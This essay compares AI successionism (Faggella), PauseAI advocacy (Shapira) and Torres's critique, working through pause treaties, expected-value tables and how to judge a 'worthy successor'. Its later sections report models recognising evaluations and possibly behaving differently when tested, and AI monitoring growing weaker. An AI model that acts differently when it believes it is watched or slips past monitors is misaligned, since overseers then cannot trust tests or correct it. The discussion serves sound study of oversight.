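Émile Torres would be suspicious of both Faggella and Shapira. Torres objects that the label "AI successionism" leaves out people who want to become posthuman themselves. Torres also distinguishes a "replacement view", on which posthumans should take humanity's place, from a "coexistence view", on which the two live side by side, but thinks coexistence is wholly implausible. Posthumans would have no reason to keep ordinary humans, Torres argues, because they would be useless to posthumans and would use up resources.

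Whether a successor is worthy is a separate question from whether it descends from humans. An uploaded person who became a tyrant would be a bad successor despite being an extension of us, while a new machine could be a good one. Faggella judges a successor by what it is like, so he could in principle reject the uploaded tyrant and accept the machine.

Although Shapira campaigns against human extinction, he would accept a world of uploaded humans with no biological ones, which is close to the position Torres says the label conceals. He didn't say how the biological humans would disappear, which matters a good deal. If they all chose to upload, they could disappear without anyone dying against their will. The species would still be extinct, but calling this "extinction" in the same sense as a massacre would be misleading about what happened to the people.

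Torres's claim that the view is widespread has some support. *Why I am not a successionist* reports only its author's impression that a large fraction of the AI safety community would endorse replacement by a sufficiently aligned and advanced AI, and this concerns AIs more than enhanced humans. Torres also cites Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who has written that uploaded minds might one day help humanity transcend its physical limits. Torres concedes that Amodei would probably never say in public that biological humans should die out. Amodei counts as an example only if Torres is right that posthumans would inevitably get rid of everyone else.

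The argument for that resembles Shapira's reason for expecting an unaligned superintelligence to kill people, which is that it would have a use for the space they take up. But Shapira's machine doesn't care about humans, while posthumans who had once been human, or who had human parents, might care a great deal. People do keep land for animals that earn them nothing. Torres may be right that such goodwill wouldn't survive centuries of competition for resources, but treats this as obvious when it isn't. The astronomer Milan Ćirković (2026), in *The penalty of Adams*, an essay on two recent books about these movements, also resists lumping the movements together and calls the symmetry between transhumanism and antihumanism false.

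Torres's argument is a stronger objection to a more comforting version of Faggella's view, in which a worthy successor runs the galaxy and people live on happily in a corner of it. Those people would survive only as long as the successor's goodwill lasted. A successor could be conscious and autopoietic without having any goodwill toward humans, so if Faggella wants humans to survive the handover, he needs to add goodwill to his criteria for a worthy successor.

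## The case for slowing AGI

A successor that must be conscious, endlessly inventive and kind to the people it displaces is harder to build than one that only has to be powerful, and it will probably take longer. That gives Faggella a reason to want AGI later. Shapira wants it later because he expects the first superintelligence to wipe people out.

### What to slow, and until when

PauseAI, the group Shapira volunteers with, wants an international treaty to halt the training of the most powerful general-purpose systems until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. The treaty would still allow narrow tools, such as programs that read medical scans. Enforcement would probably depend on chips, because training a leading model takes huge numbers of specialised ones, which few companies can make. Enforcement would get harder if better methods let developers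 train a dangerous system with fewer chips.

In March 2026, Shapira discussed a "pause button" policy at the writer Claire Berlinski's weekly symposium. A pause would need inspectors and treaties, which take years to set up and would have to be in place first. In another 2026 interview, with the podcaster Nathan Labenz, Shapira welcomed a US government ban on Fable, one of Anthropic's models, and talked about preparing for a pause. A ban on one model is a much smaller measure than a pause, since other developers can keep working.

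He also used what he calls the Icarus graph, "Heaven, Then Hell". The name suggests that life with AI keeps improving until it suddenly becomes terrible, as Icarus flew higher until the sun melted his wings. If that is right, governments can't wait for obvious harm before they act. But it would be hard for any politician to halt a technology while most of its users were happy with it.

Both of PauseAI's conditions for ending the delay are relevant to Shapira. He argued in Berkeley that even aligned superintelligence would be lethal because rival owners would fight, so solving alignment wouldn't be enough by itself. He gave up much of that claim under questioning, and might now accept less than both conditions.

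Faggella approaches the subject through governance. He interviewed the MIT professor Max Tegmark for *The Lynchpin Factors to Achieving AGI Governance*, at an event alongside the 2025 AI summit in Paris, and Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher on existential risk, for *Crucial Updates on the Evolving AGI Risk Landscape*. His guests' proposals aren't necessarily his own. He hasn't set out a programme himself, but his definition of a worthy successor suggests he would need a treaty to cover any system capable of taking over, bind the rival states and companies that might build such a system, and last until somebody had a successor good enough to be put in charge.

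Both men could therefore sign the same treaty and later disagree about when to end it. Suppose a laboratory builds an obedient superintelligence with no inner experience, and its owners have a reliable agreement not to fight. Shapira could then agree to end the pause. Faggella might be glad to have the machine as a tool, but it couldn't be the successor to humanity he wants. If the laboratory instead builds a conscious, admirable mind that takes no orders, Faggella might be ready to let it succeed humanity, but PauseAI's demand for democratic control would rule that out.

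Shapira has looked for policies that people can support for different reasons. He and Liam Robins, a student whose P(doom) rose from about 3% to 8% during their conversation, discussed measures that make sense at every level of P(doom). Shapira called them "Pareto optimal", a term from economics for an arrangement in which nobody can gain without someone else losing. Better testing might suit everyone from Robins to Shapira. A ten-year pause probably wouldn't, because someone with a P(doom) of 3% could reasonably think it would do more harm than good.

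It is also easy to agree to slow down while nobody has said what that involves. *Three AI's Reveal Why AI Could End Humanity* (Shalev, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei went on CBS and asked the industry to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed within hours. Competitors can say this sincerely and still keep racing, since none wants to be the only one to stop.

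### Why someone who wants a successor might wait

Suppose that if people build AGI now, there is a 10% chance that the successor is worthy. A delay would raise the chance to 12% but cost 1% of the future's value. Count a worthy successor's future as 1 and any other as 0. These numbers are invented, and the comparison is:

Build now: 0.10

Wait: 0.12 × 0.99 = 0.1188

Waiting is better by almost a fifth. The delay would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of a worthy successor above 0.10 ÷ 0.99, or about 10.1%.

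The 1% is also far more than a short delay would lose. If the future lasts a billion years and each year is worth the same, 1% of it is ten million years. A ten-year pause would lose only one part in a hundred million, so almost any improvement in the odds would justify it. Someone who thinks the best possible future belongs to machines can therefore be more patient than someone who only wants better medicine by 2035.

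All of this assumes that delay improves the odds. If careful developers stop and a careless one takes the lead, the chance of a good outcome might fall from 10% to 9%, which makes waiting worse even if the delay does no harm itself. So it matters a great deal who has to obey the treaty. A company that pauses alone might learn a lot about building a good successor, only for a rival to build a bad one.

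### If an unworthy successor has value too

Nick Bostrom's essay *Astronomical Waste* makes a well-known utilitarian argument for caution about extinction. Utilitarians judge actions by how much well-being they produce for everyone affected. Bostrom argues that extinction would destroy nearly everything the future could hold, while a delay would lose only a tiny fraction of it, so even a small reduction in the risk justifies a long delay.

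That works for an asteroid, which would leave no civilisation behind. But an AI that replaced humanity would still exist, and it might fill the galaxy with minds that have well-being of their own. A utilitarian has to count their well-being as much as anyone's, so critics of delay object that people who treat an AI takeover as the loss of everything are favouring their own species.

The calculation above gave an unworthy successor a value of 0, which assumes this objection is wrong. The table gives an unworthy successor some value and keeps the other numbers the same.

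| Value of an unworthy successor's future (worthy = 1) | Build now | Wait | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.119 | Wait |
| 0.5 | 0.550 | 0.554 | Wait, barely |
| 0.9 | 0.910 | 0.903 | Build now |

If an unworthy successor's future would be worth more than about 65% of a worthy one's, waiting for a better successor would gain too little to justify the delay. If the loss from delay were far less than 1%, that threshold would be much closer to 100%.

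Shapira could reply that the true value is close to 0, since he expects an uncontrolled superintelligence to care only about copying itself. A utilitarian can accept this forecast without any preference for humans. The critics can fairly ask for evidence, since future AIs will learn from human writing and may pick up much of what people value. But in this example Shapira only needs to show that the machines would fall well short of the best ones, not that they would be worthless.

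The objection seems to hardly apply to Faggella. He already accepts that value doesn't depend on being human, and he can still want a delay because some successors would be far better than others, a reason that doesn't favour our species. He hasn't made this reply himself, but it follows from his insistence on a worthy successor. It does require worthy successors to be much better than unworthy ones, and his belief that most of the value in the universe is still undiscovered is a reason to think they would be.

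The part of the objection about people alive today is harder to answer. About 68 million people will die each year over the next decade or so. That is 680 million in ten years, or about 8.3% of everyone now alive. Suppose, very generously to AI, that a safe superintelligence would prevent all of these deaths from the day it arrived, and that an unsafe one would kill everybody.

If the risk of doom is 2%, a person alive today has a 98% chance of surviving without a pause. The average chance of living through a ten-year pause is 91.7%, so a pause would lower the chance of survival for people alive now even if it removed the risk of doom entirely. At Shapira's estimate of 50%, the chance of survival without a pause is 50%, and a pause would improve it if it brought the risk below about 45.5%, because 0.917 × 0.545 is 0.50. Shapira could therefore justify the pause without considering future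 generations if ten years of work lowered his estimate by more than about 4.5 percentage points.

Those figures overstate the harm of a pause, because no machine would cure every disease immediately and medicine would keep improving without superintelligence. But they do show that Shapira's case for a pause depends heavily on his high P(doom). Someone with a P(doom) of 2% has to justify a pause by appealing to future generations or to the intrinsic value of humanity's survival.

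Most people may care less about whether humanity continues than campaigners assume. Many would choose a century of utopia for everyone alive, even if humans then painlessly died out and conscious aliens settled the planet, over two years of misery after which a new set of humans carried on. But nobody is offering a guaranteed century of utopia, and a person can prefer it to misery while still wanting humanity to continue.

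Faggella could say that a slightly better chance of a galaxy full of extraordinary minds outweighs hundreds of millions of deaths from old age and disease. This fits his view, though he hasn't said it in answer to this objection. It would be hard to tell the families of the people who died waiting, especially as he might be asking them to wait for something that replaces them.

### How to tell a worthy successor from an unworthy one

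A delay improves the odds only if people use it to learn something, and Faggella thinks the most useful thing to learn is how to recognise a worthy successor before it has any power. The obvious method is an exam. Suppose that 10% of candidates are worthy and that 95% of those pass. If only 20% of the unworthy ones pass, the chance that a candidate who passes is worthy rises from 10% to about 35%. But if the unworthy ones know what the examiners want and 95% of them pass too, the exam provides no information and the chance stays at 10%.

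Current models already recognise many of their tests. When Anthropic audited its model Claude Mythos 5.2, investigators used tools that read the model's internal states to look for cases in which it treated the situation as a test and let that shape a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, by the pseudonymous writer cheema (2026), reports that the investigators found this in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model. That doesn't mean Mythos was hiding anything bad. A model that knows it is being tested may change only minor things and be just as honest when it isn't, but investigators can't establish this by watching the test.

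In the same post, cheema complains that the company says little about how the awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The complaint seems right to me, because a model that is more careful in tests than elsewhere is a much bigger problem than one that is slightly more talkative.

A mind fit to steer the future would surely notice that people were testing it, so examiners can't rely on hiding the test. They would need evidence that the mind behaves the same whether or not it thinks anyone is watching, or a way to read its goals directly. Even then, no test can reproduce the most important situation, in which nobody is left who could stop the mind.

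Developers can also monitor an AI while it works, often by having another AI review its actions and the reasoning text it uses to plan them. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening. An earlier AISI study, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, drew on 25 expert interviews and divided oversight into audits before release, monitoring during use and investigation after something goes wrong. Investigation would be of little use after a handover, because the people who found the mistake could no longer correct it.

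Faggella requires a successor to be conscious, but neither exams nor monitoring would show whether a candidate is. An AI trained on human writing can describe grief or the taste of coffee whether or not it feels anything. The critics of delay also need to know whether a candidate is conscious, since most utilitarians would count no well-being in an AI civilisation without experience.

In Doom Debates' *Liron Debunks The Most Common "AI Won't Kill Us" Arguments*, Shapira said that people sometimes have to do their best without a perfect test, and gave the James Webb Space Telescope as an example. Its engineers couldn't send a crew to repair it, but they understood optics and mechanics well enough to trust their calculations. Nobody understands consciousness, or how training produces a mind's goals, nearly as well. A delay might have to last until somebody does, and nobody can say how long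 that would take.

If models keep getting more capable and harder to oversee during a slowdown, people might end up less able to judge a candidate successor than they are now. It would be better to stop making models more powerful and keep studying the existing ones, though researchers might then learn little about minds far beyond them.

If that research never succeeds, Shapira could keep the pause going and still have a human future to protect. Faggella would have a worse problem, because he would lose the successor's entire future if the delay never ended, even if there were good reasons for each extra year.
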